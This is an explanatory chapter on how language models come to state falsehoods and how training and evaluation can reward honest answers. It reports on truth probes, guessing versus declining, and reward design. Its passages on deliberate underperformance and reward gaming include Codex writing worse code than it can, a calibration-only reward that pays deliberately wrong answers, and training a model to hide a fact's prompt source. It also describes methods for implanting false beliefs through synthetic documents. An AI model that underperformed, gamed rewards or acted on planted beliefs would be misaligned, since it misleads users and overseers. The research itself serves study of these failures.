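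Developers can also restore information about a document's source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) trained models with 600 million to 8 billion weights on documents preceded by their web addresses for the first 90 percent of pretraining, then on the text alone for the rest. These models did better on later tasks, and users could steer them by adding an address to a prompt. Tests with scrambled addresses showed that the main benefit came from grouping documents by source, so the model didn't need to recognise the name of a reputable publisher. The tests did not address whether the labels made answers more truthful.

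Filtering out unreliable documents is the blunter alternative. It removes some myths directly, but developers have to know which documents are wrong, and a textbook with an outdated claim would probably pass the filter. The one-layer model also suggests that if filtering removed all false text, training would not teach a model to tell true text from false.

Identifying reliable sources helps a model only if it uses that information. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts from different sources. The models favored institutional sources, such as governments and newspapers, but repeating a less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. According to *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), the Learn2Discern benchmark separately measures two failures: misjudging a source's reliability and making too little use of a correct judgment.

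### How a probe finds a truth direction

If models do keep track of truth, researchers should be able to find the signal inside them. A truth direction is a direction in a model's internal vectors along which true and false statements separate. To find one, researchers run the model on statements whose truth they know, record the vector h at the last token of each, and fit a linear probe:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

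The fitted vector w is the truth direction, and b sets the dividing line. A simpler method computes w as the average vector for true statements minus the average for false ones. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared several kinds of probe and found that both methods worked reasonably well and that accuracy was highest in the middle layers.

In 2022 Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels. It looks for a direction in a model's activations that assigns opposite values to a statement and its negation, since exactly one of the two should be true. Other properties also reverse under negation, so the method could find one of those instead.

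Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that truth directions carry over from one kind of statement to another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked this by comparing their probes with classifiers given only the wording. The probes and classifiers were trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then tested on statements about Spanish translations of English words. The wording classifier scored 0.49, about the same as guessing, while the probes for models with 13 and 70 billion weights both scored 0.97. The two sets of statements share almost no vocabulary, so the probes must have found something more general than wording.

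In the same recheck, a probe fitted only on "larger than" statements failed on "smaller than" statements. It scored 0.07 for the 13-billion-weight model, which means it got nearly all of them backwards, and 0.55 for the 70-billion-weight model.

### What else a probe might measure

A probe that has found truth should work on negated statements as well as plain ones. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann showed that early probes which worked on plain statements did not generalise to negated ones. Marks and Tegmark took such failures as a sign that the probes might have learned features that merely correlate with truth in their training data.

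Part of the problem is which layer the probe reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes fitted on simple facts at layer 4 or later were nearly perfect on similar facts. On negated facts, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, so they consistently called true statements false. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds. The early probes were probably responding to how well words such as "Paris" and "France" go together, which adding "not" doesn't change.

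A probe that handles negation could still be measuring consensus or plausibility. "Paris is the capital of France" is true, common in the corpus and agreed on by experts, so a probe fitted on such statements can't separate these properties. The success on Spanish translations makes the frequency of exact sentences an unlikely explanation, since few people have ever written any particular comparison of two numbers, but it doesn't rule out plausibility. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the "truth" that models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. A direction that tracks this consistency could classify the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains as true.

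*How Context Shapes Truth* measures how the surrounding text changes the angle and length of the vector that separates true statements from false ones, so a direction fitted on sentences without context may not work in a conversation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes what can go wrong when researchers fit a probe only on cases where a model complies with its instructions. The truth and the prescribed answer can be perfectly correlated in those cases, so the probe may learn to predict the prescribed answer instead of the truth. It may then fail on new cases, even though another linear probe could still recover the truth.

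### Implanting false facts

Researchers can change the text to find out whether the internal signal follows it or the world. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a study from a research programme at Anthropic, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The false facts ranged from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F.

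The researchers compared three methods. The first was to assert the fact in the prompt. The second was to edit the weights directly, much as Meng and colleagues had done with the Space Needle. The third was to train the model on 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 documents, written by another model, that treated the fact as true. They tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, kept asserting it when challenged, and represented it internally the way it represents true statements.

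Training on documents worked best. A model that had learned the cake temperature used it when writing code for a smart oven, and the belief also affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. The model usually kept such beliefs when a second model argued against them for four turns. In a related test on Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference. Beliefs from prompts also affected related tasks, but the model often abandoned them when challenged, and direct edits did poorly throughout. Claims that contradict basic science were more fragile. The model that had learned the wrong law of gravity applied it to physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

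Slocum and colleagues then fitted a standard truth probe on ordinary facts. After document training implanted falsehoods in a model, the probe classified most of them as true and the original facts as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. It also classified as true many claims that were only asserted in a prompt, even though the model later abandoned them under pressure. The probe's classification alone therefore doesn't show whether a model will maintain a claim under pressure.

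A stricter test gave a more mixed result. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims together in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 claims that they had not implanted, and fitted probes to find the false ones. They tested each claim with a probe fitted on the other 59. This method detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about recent events before then. Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not represent the claim as false. Slocum and colleagues found that their probe responded partly to how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do.

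These documents are an extreme case of a consistent error, since all 40,000 agree, whereas people contradict a popular myth more often. But the experiment shows that next-word training can make a model act on a falsehood and shift its internal signal to match, provided the claim doesn't conflict too strongly with what else the model has learned. According to an appendix to the study, how credible the documents appeared made little difference, which is a reason not to expect too much from learned trust in sources.

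Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, went further and trained a single model to accept any fact in a marked part of its prompt. They measured how often it acted on a new false fact without mentioning where the fact came from. The rate rose from 9 percent for the original Qwen3-8B to 65 percent after training with documents about 100 facts, and to 86 percent with 10,000. They also decoded the model's middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". The original model produced many of these terms when the marked section contained a false fact, while the trained model produced about as few as it did for true facts. In some versions, further training rewarded the model for not naming the prompt as its source, and they warn that this makes their measure harder to trust.

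### When the model plays Aristotle

A model asked to speak as Aristotle will say that the Sun orbits the Earth. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether the model's truth signal also changes. They used ten historical figures and five general types of person from the past. For each, they collected false statements that the person would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether, and false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected.

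They fitted probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and scaled the scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one 1. They also had each model assert a false claim, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training. In the first, the model learned from 300 answers written in character. The second, Open Character Training, also teaches the character's outlook. The third uses bad medical advice to produce "emergent misalignment", in which training on narrow harmful material makes a model misbehave much more widely.

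| Training | Shift toward "true" | False claims defended | False claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable, because its shift is for statements that deny or praise historical atrocities, while its other two figures cover a wider set of claims. The first row gives the clearest result. The model took on the character's identity in 98.4 percent of tests, but its truth signal hardly moved and it usually withdrew the character's false beliefs when challenged. It defended 64.9 percent of the true statements that the character would also have believed, so it wasn't just giving in to pressure.

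Merely prompting the model to play a character also left the truth signal largely unchanged. This seems to conflict with the finding that prompts could shift the signal, but Slocum and colleagues chose prompts to make the model treat a claim as true, while Sturgeon and colleagues only asked it to play a character. A model can apparently keep a character's opinions separate from what it represents as true, much as it can predict what a character in a novel will say. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

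For the models trained on answers in character, a statement's probe score weakly predicted whether the model would defend it, with an average correlation of 0.21. The models defended about 7 percent of statements scoring one standard deviation below the average and 27 percent of those scoring one above. Someone with access to a model's weights can use such a signal to look for answers that the model represents as false. A user who has only the answer gets less protection from the signal, because the model can assert a claim that it represents as false when the context calls for it.

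## What imitation teaches, and how prediction differs from it

A model can represent one answer as true and still write another when the context calls for it. Step 5 of the argument wrongly assumes that a model with the right answer will give it. Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, which engineers also use for robots and self-driving cars, and it does not teach a model to give the right answer whenever it has it.

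### The best imitator copies the mistakes

MIT's *Underactuated Robotics*, a course text, defines imitation learning as learning a policy from a collection of demonstrations. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a situation. Nobody has to specify a reward or a cost. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, training raises the probability of whatever the demonstrators did:

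$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

D is the collection of demonstrations, s a situation, a the action a demonstrator took in it, and π the policy with weights θ. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so this formula is the prediction loss with its sign reversed. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra) lists text generation among the uses of imitation learning. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls imitation learning the dominant paradigm for understanding how language models are trained.

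The MIT text adds that researchers usually assume the demonstrations come from an optimal or nearly optimal policy. That assumption is reasonable for a skilled driver, but it is a poor description of people who post on the web in general.

Suppose writers answer a question correctly 50 percent of the time, repeat a common mistake 30 percent of the time, and write "not sure" 20 percent of the time. The table compares three models that might learn from these answers.

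| Model | Correct | Common mistake | "Not sure" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitator | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.49 bits |
| Mostly avoids the mistake | 79% | 1% | 20% | 2.63 bits |
| Nearly always correct | 98% | 1% | 1% | 3.34 bits |

The perfect imitator has the lowest loss, and the most accurate model has the highest. This would be so even if the perfect imitator could identify the right answer, because that would not help it predict whether the next writer will get the answer wrong. It would help only if the context gave some sign of how reliable the writer was.

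Greedy decoding would always give the right answer here, but it would also remove every "not sure". If software instead samples from the unchanged probabilities, "not sure" appears at random in a fifth of the answers. That rate reflects how often the writers were unsure and doesn't indicate whether the model has the answer.

### Writers who know more, and writers who know less

Leo Gao's *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) describes what happens when the demonstrator and the model have different information. A railway clerk, for example, might answer customers' questions with a timetable on her desk. The transcripts contain her answers, such as "The last train leaves at 22:14", but not the timetable. A model trained on them learns to answer questions about trains with a time, stated confidently, and will do the same when asked about a station it has no information on.

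Gao sets this out with a standard identity from probability theory:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here x is what the demonstrator writes and h is information that she has and the model lacks. Sampling x from the left-hand side is equivalent to guessing h and then writing as though one had observed it. The model therefore states an invented departure time in the same words as a real one. Gao points out that nothing in the output marks it as a guess.

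The mismatch also matters when the model is more capable than the people it imitates. A model that is much better at mental arithmetic than they are will still use a calculator as often as they do. If they write "I don't know" in response to questions the model could answer, it learns to withhold the answer. Gao considers this less dangerous than making things up, though it can make a model look less knowledgeable than it is.

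Gao's title is compatible with the finding by Kalai and colleagues that pretraining tends to make models well calibrated, because the finding is about the probabilities a model assigns and the title is about the text it produces. If a model has no information about a woman's birthday, it can give each of 365 days a probability of 1/365, which is perfectly calibrated. But software then picks one of those days, and the reader usually sees only a sentence such as "She was born on 4 March", which expresses no doubt.

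John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the same idea to post-training in a 2023 lecture. According to The Decoder, he gave the example of a fine-tuning question that asks for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the correct answer "Solo". (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, here questions with sample answers.) The example teaches the model to give answers it has stored if it learned the title during pretraining, but otherwise teaches it to answer even when it has no stored answer. The people who write the examples can't tell which of these they are teaching, because they don't know what the model learned in pretraining.

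In an essay based on the lecture, Goldberg (2023) adds that a model might only memorise the unfamiliar answer, which would do no harm but little good. But if it generalises from such examples, it would learn to make things up. Goldberg also says that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers may learn to invent answers to questions that only ChatGPT could answer, and to decline questions that it could have answered but ChatGPT could not.

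### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this conjecture in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. To find out which Wikidata facts the model already knew, they asked about each fact with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples, and collected one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, and 36 percent of the facts were unknown. They classed a fact as highly known if all ten greedy answers were right, and as "maybe known" if only some were.

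They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of questions with correct answers, and tested them on other questions. The table gives their accuracy at the best stopping point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, and again after 50 passes, when the model had learned the whole set.

| Facts in the training set | All test questions, best point | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, best point | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
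|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and the damage came as it learned them. After 50 passes on true but unfamiliar answers, it got only 55.8 percent right on questions that it had always answered correctly before. Across all their training sets, Gekhman and colleagues fitted the relation

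$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

where the two N's count the known and unknown examples the model had learned so far and |D| is the size of the training set. The formula accounts for 86 percent of the variation in accuracy. Learning an unfamiliar fact cost about as much as learning to use a familiar one gained. The same pattern appeared on kinds of question that were absent from the training set.

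Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, and so did replacing the unfamiliar answers with "I don't know" in a training set that was half known and half unknown. At the best stopping point, the model trained with these replacements answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right, while the model trained on the original answers got 43.0 percent of all questions right. The replacements reduced wrong answers from 57 percent of all questions to about 22 percent. They also reduced right answers from 43 percent to about 36 percent, so the model must have declined some questions that it could have answered.

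### Forgetting or a habit of making things up

Later experiments have repeated the result on newer models, but researchers disagree about its cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The smallest model's accuracy on other facts it had known well rose to 93 percent as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. With no unknown facts in the training set, accuracy stayed near 96 percent.

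If learning new facts lowers a model's accuracy by teaching it to answer without knowledge, any unfamiliar fact should have this effect. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by assigning invented places to real countries. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented places, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points. The codes lowered it by no more than 4 points at any scale, although the model had learned them just as completely. In a smaller run with 10,000 places, the drop in accuracy grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more like real ones. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly overwrite or disturb old ones stored under similar names, so that learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more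 likely to place Milan there.

This is good evidence about why models lose facts they had. It is weaker evidence about Schulman and Goldberg's conjecture, which mainly concerns questions whose answers a model never had. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested such questions directly on Llama 2 7B. They hypothesized that a model that can't learn the answer to each unfamiliar example will learn the best single guess for all of them and fall back on that guess later.

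In one experiment, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions. The answers to familiar questions were spread evenly from A to D, while the answers to unfamiliar ones were always B or C, equally often. On familiar test questions, the model favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions approached an even split between B and C. In another experiment, they relabelled unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. They trained a third model on the same number of "I don't know" labels, but assigned them regardless of familiarity, and the model's replies did not track familiarity either. A model can evidently learn how to respond when it doesn't know the answer, and ordinary question-and-answer data teaches it to give an answer anyway.

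Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found signs that a learned habit may also contribute when models lose facts. They worked mainly with a small Qwen model and invented biographies. When all the training facts of one type, such as each person's university, were new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. The same number of new facts did less harm if the training set still included known facts of that type. The model also attended less to the person's name, the one part of the question that could retrieve the answer. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of the attention and accuracy, which suggests that many of the old facts were still stored.

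Both mechanisms probably operate, but their effect is likely smaller in practice than in these experiments. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, its factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak but ended only 2.6 points below where it started. Penalising changes in the model's output probabilities during fine-tuning reduced the fall from the peak to 1.7 points.

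Fine-tuning is a poor way to supply missing facts. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model scored up to 80 percent on questions similar to its training data but retrieved none of the new entities with uncommon names.

### Bugs that lead to more bugs

Code is useful for testing whether a model performs as well as it can, because a program either works or fails. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a model that OpenAI fine-tuned on public code. When a user's code contained subtle mistakes, Codex tended to continue it with worse code than it was able to write, and this code could look good but still be wrong.

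Prediction explains why a model writes more bugs after seeing buggy code, without assuming that it has become worse at programming. If half of all programmers put a bug in 5 percent of their functions and the other half put one in 40 percent, the first function from an unknown programmer has a 22.5 percent chance of containing a bug. If it does contain one, the chance that the programmer belongs to the second group rises to 89 percent, and the chance of a bug in the next function rises to 36 percent. A perfect predictor would therefore write a bug in that next function 36 percent of the time, however well it could program.

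The Codex paper calls this misalignment rather than incompetence, because the system can do the task but doesn't. In the paper's example, the trend with model size indicated that the problem would persist and might get worse in larger models. We would expect this if larger models are better at judging a programmer from a few lines of code.

It is less clear whether the effect persists in current coding assistants. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) describes GPT-3.5 completing a piece of code with the same faulty call that the original programmer had written and later corrected. This is a related failure, but the model may have memorised the old version, since public revision histories contain both buggy and corrected code. GPT-3.5 is also several generations old. Developers now train coding models with rewards for programs that pass tests, which should make buggy prompts less likely to produce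 buggy code, so the 2021 forecast about scale may hold only for models that learn by prediction alone.

### Harder to predict than to write

Shurui Liu's course notes, *Imitation Learning*, state the usual view that behaviour cloning can't reliably do better than the demonstrator. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that this is the wrong way to think about language models. The argument has four steps.

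1. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the actual next token, whatever process produced it.
2. Some tokens are harder to predict than they were to write.
3. So the loss can keep falling after a model reaches the ability of the people who wrote the text.
4. A system that predicts such text well would therefore not be limited to human ability, and need not think as people do.

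Nobody disputes the first step, which only restates the formula for the loss. Yudkowsky's simplest example of the second step is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. To write "2021, 43, 47", someone picks 43 and 47 and multiplies them. The model gets 2021 first, so it has to factor 2021 to predict the primes. If it assigns equal probability to all 21 two-digit primes, its loss on the first factor is about 4.4 bits, compared with almost zero if it can factor.

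Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. A scientist writing a results section copies down what the instruments recorded, while a model would have to work out how the experiment went. A reporter already knows yesterday's events, which a model would have to infer. A poet may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Even arithmetic mistakes, which take no skill to make, can be hard to predict, because predicting them requires a good deal of knowledge about arithmetic and about the person making them.

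In Gao's terms, the writer has information h that the model lacks. Yudkowsky points out that a better model can sometimes infer h from the context, and that doing so lowers its loss, so training pushes the model toward becoming more capable than the writers it learns from. When it can't infer h, it guesses, which produces the confident invention that Gao describes. For example, if a text gives the product of two large enough primes and then the primes themselves, no foreseeable model will be able to do more than guess the primes.

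The third step follows from the second, and critics in the essay's comments mostly accept it, but they dispute how much it establishes. Some object that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a real model will reach, which depends on its design and its limited computation. Critics also dispute the claim that the training task is harder than "being an actual human". They argue that a person's own task has no ceiling either, since a cleverer person would do better at it, and that predicting the world well enough to live an ordinary life is easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly. These objections don't refute the narrower claim that human ability is not enough to predict all human text.

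The fourth step and the title are weaker. One reviewer objects that an argument about the training task does not establish what kind of thing training produces. A model could lower its loss for a long time by getting better at common phrases and topics, without ever learning to factor. Real training often stops at shortcuts, as it did with the taxi models, which predicted journeys well from a street map full of impossible roads. The reviewer also considers the question somewhat academic by 2024, because developers no longer train models on human text alone.

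### Whether text supplies a ground truth

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, came close to the opposite conclusion in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that language models learn what a person would say, not what will happen. He said that a learner that acts in the world finds out whether its expectation was right, but a language model has no such ground truth because nothing defines the right thing to say. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token was itself a goal, Sutton answered that such predictions don't affect what comes next.

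The next token in a document is a ground truth that the model doesn't control, and training corrects the model whenever it predicts badly. The claim that there is no ground truth is therefore too strong if taken literally. Sometimes that token depends on a fact about the world. The number after "the boiling point of triphosgene is" was originally measured with a thermometer, then copied from one source to another. The Othello model learned the state of a board from lists of moves alone, because the rules of the game constrained which moves could appear in them.

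The claim is much stronger when a person's belief determined the token. When a document repeats the myth that "most of us use only" ten percent of our brains, the words after "only" show what the writer believed, but not whether it is true. That text would not correct a model that had already learned the myth. A model in pretraining also can't test a guess by trying it, as a baker can with an oven temperature. It has to rely on the tests that people happened to carry out and write down.

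Patel replied more broadly that imitation can give a model a useful starting point for learning from experience later. Sutton rejected this too, arguing that a starting point only counts as knowledge if there is some truth for it to approximate. The success of reinforcement learning on top of pretrained models supports Patel's claim that the starting point is useful in practice, but it also supports Sutton's view that feedback supplies something imitation lacks.

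Yudkowsky and Sutton disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky's argument is about how much ability predicting text can require, and Sutton's is about what the predictions are scored against. A task such as predicting exactly which wrong answer each pupil in a class will write can require superhuman skill without rewarding true answers.

### When someone asks a question

If a model has become better at a subject than the people who wrote its training text, whether its answers show this depends on what kind of document the question resembles. Given "2021" in a table of products and their factors, it should write "43, 47", because the likely continuation there is also the correct one. Given the same number in the homework of a pupil who has already made three mistakes, it should make a fourth mistake if that is what such pupils do. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who can play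 an error-prone character without being as error-prone herself. The comparison implies that the predictor will also reproduce errors when they are the likely continuation.

The same holds within a single scientific paper. The introduction may contain the researchers' mistaken guess about how an experiment will turn out, and the results section reports what happened. A very good predictor would reproduce the guess in the introduction and correct it in the results. A user who wants its best estimate of an outcome would therefore do better to prompt it with the opening of a results section, although experiments that worked are more likely to be published.

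Most questions have no such cue. A bare question about the brain could come from a quiz, a forum or an advertisement, and a base model spreads its probability over all of them. A low temperature helps only when the right answer is the most common one, as it often was for the chess models. When most writers are wrong, a model may encode the right answer and still output the false one, as Joshi and colleagues' small transformers apparently did when predicting untruthful writers.

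Asking a model for the truth helps if such requests usually come before true answers in the training text. But on TruthfulQA, a careful prompt mostly made GPT-3 say less, and the phrase "the truth about your brain" is a common way to introduce a myth. A model will give its own best answer whatever the question looks like only if training rewards answers for being right, which next-word prediction doesn't do.

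## What training on correct answers changes

"Training on correct answers" can mean any of three methods, and only the third rewards a model for being right. Suppose a team wants its model to answer "Who first ran a mile in under four minutes?" The team can give the model the answer to copy, ask people which of the model's answers they prefer, or check the model's attempts and reward the ones that pass.

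### Copying, preference and reward

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy reference answers. The model trains on the question followed by "Roger Bannister", with the same prediction loss as in pretraining, so it does best by reproducing that answer. As Schulman warned, such training can teach a model to name somebody even when it has no answer stored.

In preference training, raters compare answers that the model has written, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The model therefore does best by writing whatever the raters like most. Asked who first ran a mile in under four minutes, a rater who remembers that it was Roger Bannister will choose the answer that names him, but one who doesn't has to judge by fluency and detail. A rater who wrongly believes that people use ten percent of their brains will prefer an answer that says so.

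In correct-answer training, the model writes its own answer and a checker compares it with an answer key. Training raises the expected reward

$$J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and r(y) is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect imitator of writers who are right half the time has an expected reward of only 0.5, while a model that always gives the right answer has a reward of 1. A model that is unsure does best to put all its probability on the answer most likely to pass. The reward depends on what the model can produce by itself and on whether it is right, so of the three signals only this one scores a model on what it knows.

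The experiments below mostly use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the training program gives each answer an advantage, which compares its reward with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer out of eight passes, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38 each, so a rare success has a large effect. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

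### Why guessing pays

Post-training can teach a model to decline when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading discourages this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, so even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than declining.

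"Why Language Models Hallucinate" looks at ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but admitting to not knowing may still score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up details. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, although the benchmarks themselves don't change a model's weights. A training reward that grades answers the same way does change them.

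The alternative is to choose a confidence threshold t and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1−t) for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when p is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
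| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

With t = 0.75, a model that is 60 percent confident in its answer would on average gain 0.6 points from being right and lose 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points from being wrong. Answering would score −0.6 on average, so the model should decline. Kalai and colleagues want test writers to state the threshold in the question. The same model could then guess freely in a pub quiz and be more cautious about answering a question on a lift's load limit.

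*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument, tests how the choice of score affects whether a simple remedy appears to help. Four models from late 2025 answered the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. With the remedy, each model answered every question twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered wrong answers from 28 to 9 percent of the questions and right answers from 71 to 61 percent. The model therefore did worse on accuracy, but its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 when each wrong answer carried a penalty of 1. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern.

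The models also answered questions that stated the scoring rule. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so each would have done better by declining every question. Telling a model the penalty for a mistake evidently doesn't make it cautious enough. Real users seldom state a threshold, as the paper acknowledges, so a model also has to judge how much a mistake would matter.

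### Rewards that make room for "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the penalty in training. Their reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the rule above with t = 0.5. They trained a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B on questions from the CRAG benchmark, then tested it on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives averages over the four sets for answers given without search or documents.

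| Further training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Copying reference answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Copying, with "I don't know" for questions the model always failed | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Preference training | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reward with a neutral score for declining | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

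Training the model to copy reference answers made it less accurate and removed its refusals. Rewarding only right answers produced the most right answers but also removed the refusals, as expected from the grading argument. Under GRPO's formula, if a group contains one refusal and one wrong answer and both earn −1, neither has an advantage, so training does not favor the refusal. If the refusal earns 0 instead, its advantage is 1 and the wrong answer's is −1.

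Models trained with a neutral score for declining answer fewer questions, including some they would have gotten right. Compared with rewarding only right answers, this training lowered the Llama model's share of right answers by 5.7 points and its share of wrong answers by 42.8 points. For Qwen2.5 7B, the reductions were 10.0 and 57.7 points. When they did answer, both models were right about 60 percent of the time. Neither learned perfectly when to decline. On MuSiQue, where each question requires several facts, the trained Llama model gave 8.2 percent right answers and 16.0 percent wrong ones, so it would have scored higher by declining every question.

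Developers can adjust how cautious the model becomes. If declining earns a reward of a, answering has a higher expected reward only when confidence exceeds (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried values of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25, 50 and 75 percent. In tests on CRAG that supplied documents, wrong answers fell from 26.9 to 19.4 to 15.8 percent as the threshold rose, and right answers fell from 57.7 to 56.6 to 50.5 percent. Raising the threshold from 50 to 75 percent therefore removed about six points of right answers and fewer than four points of wrong ones, which would be worthwhile for medical questions but not for trivia.

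Teaching a model to copy "I don't know" can make it decline many other questions too. The Llama model trained on relabelled questions then declined 91.3 percent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model trained with the neutral reward solved 84.6 percent of them, slightly more than the 83.0 percent before that training.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A refusal conceals the difference between having no idea and being 45 percent sure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with each answer. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

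$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to grade their probabilities. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

On average, the first term is largest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right, and the second is smallest when the model's stated confidence matches its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60 percent, the model's average reward is 0.36 when it states 60 percent confidence and 0.20 when it states 100 percent.

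Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, the honest 60 percent answer would have an expected reward of −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero stated confidence would earn the maximum reward of 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration can lead models to do this. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic loss used in pretraining brings the problem back. An honest answer with a 50 percent chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero stated confidence.

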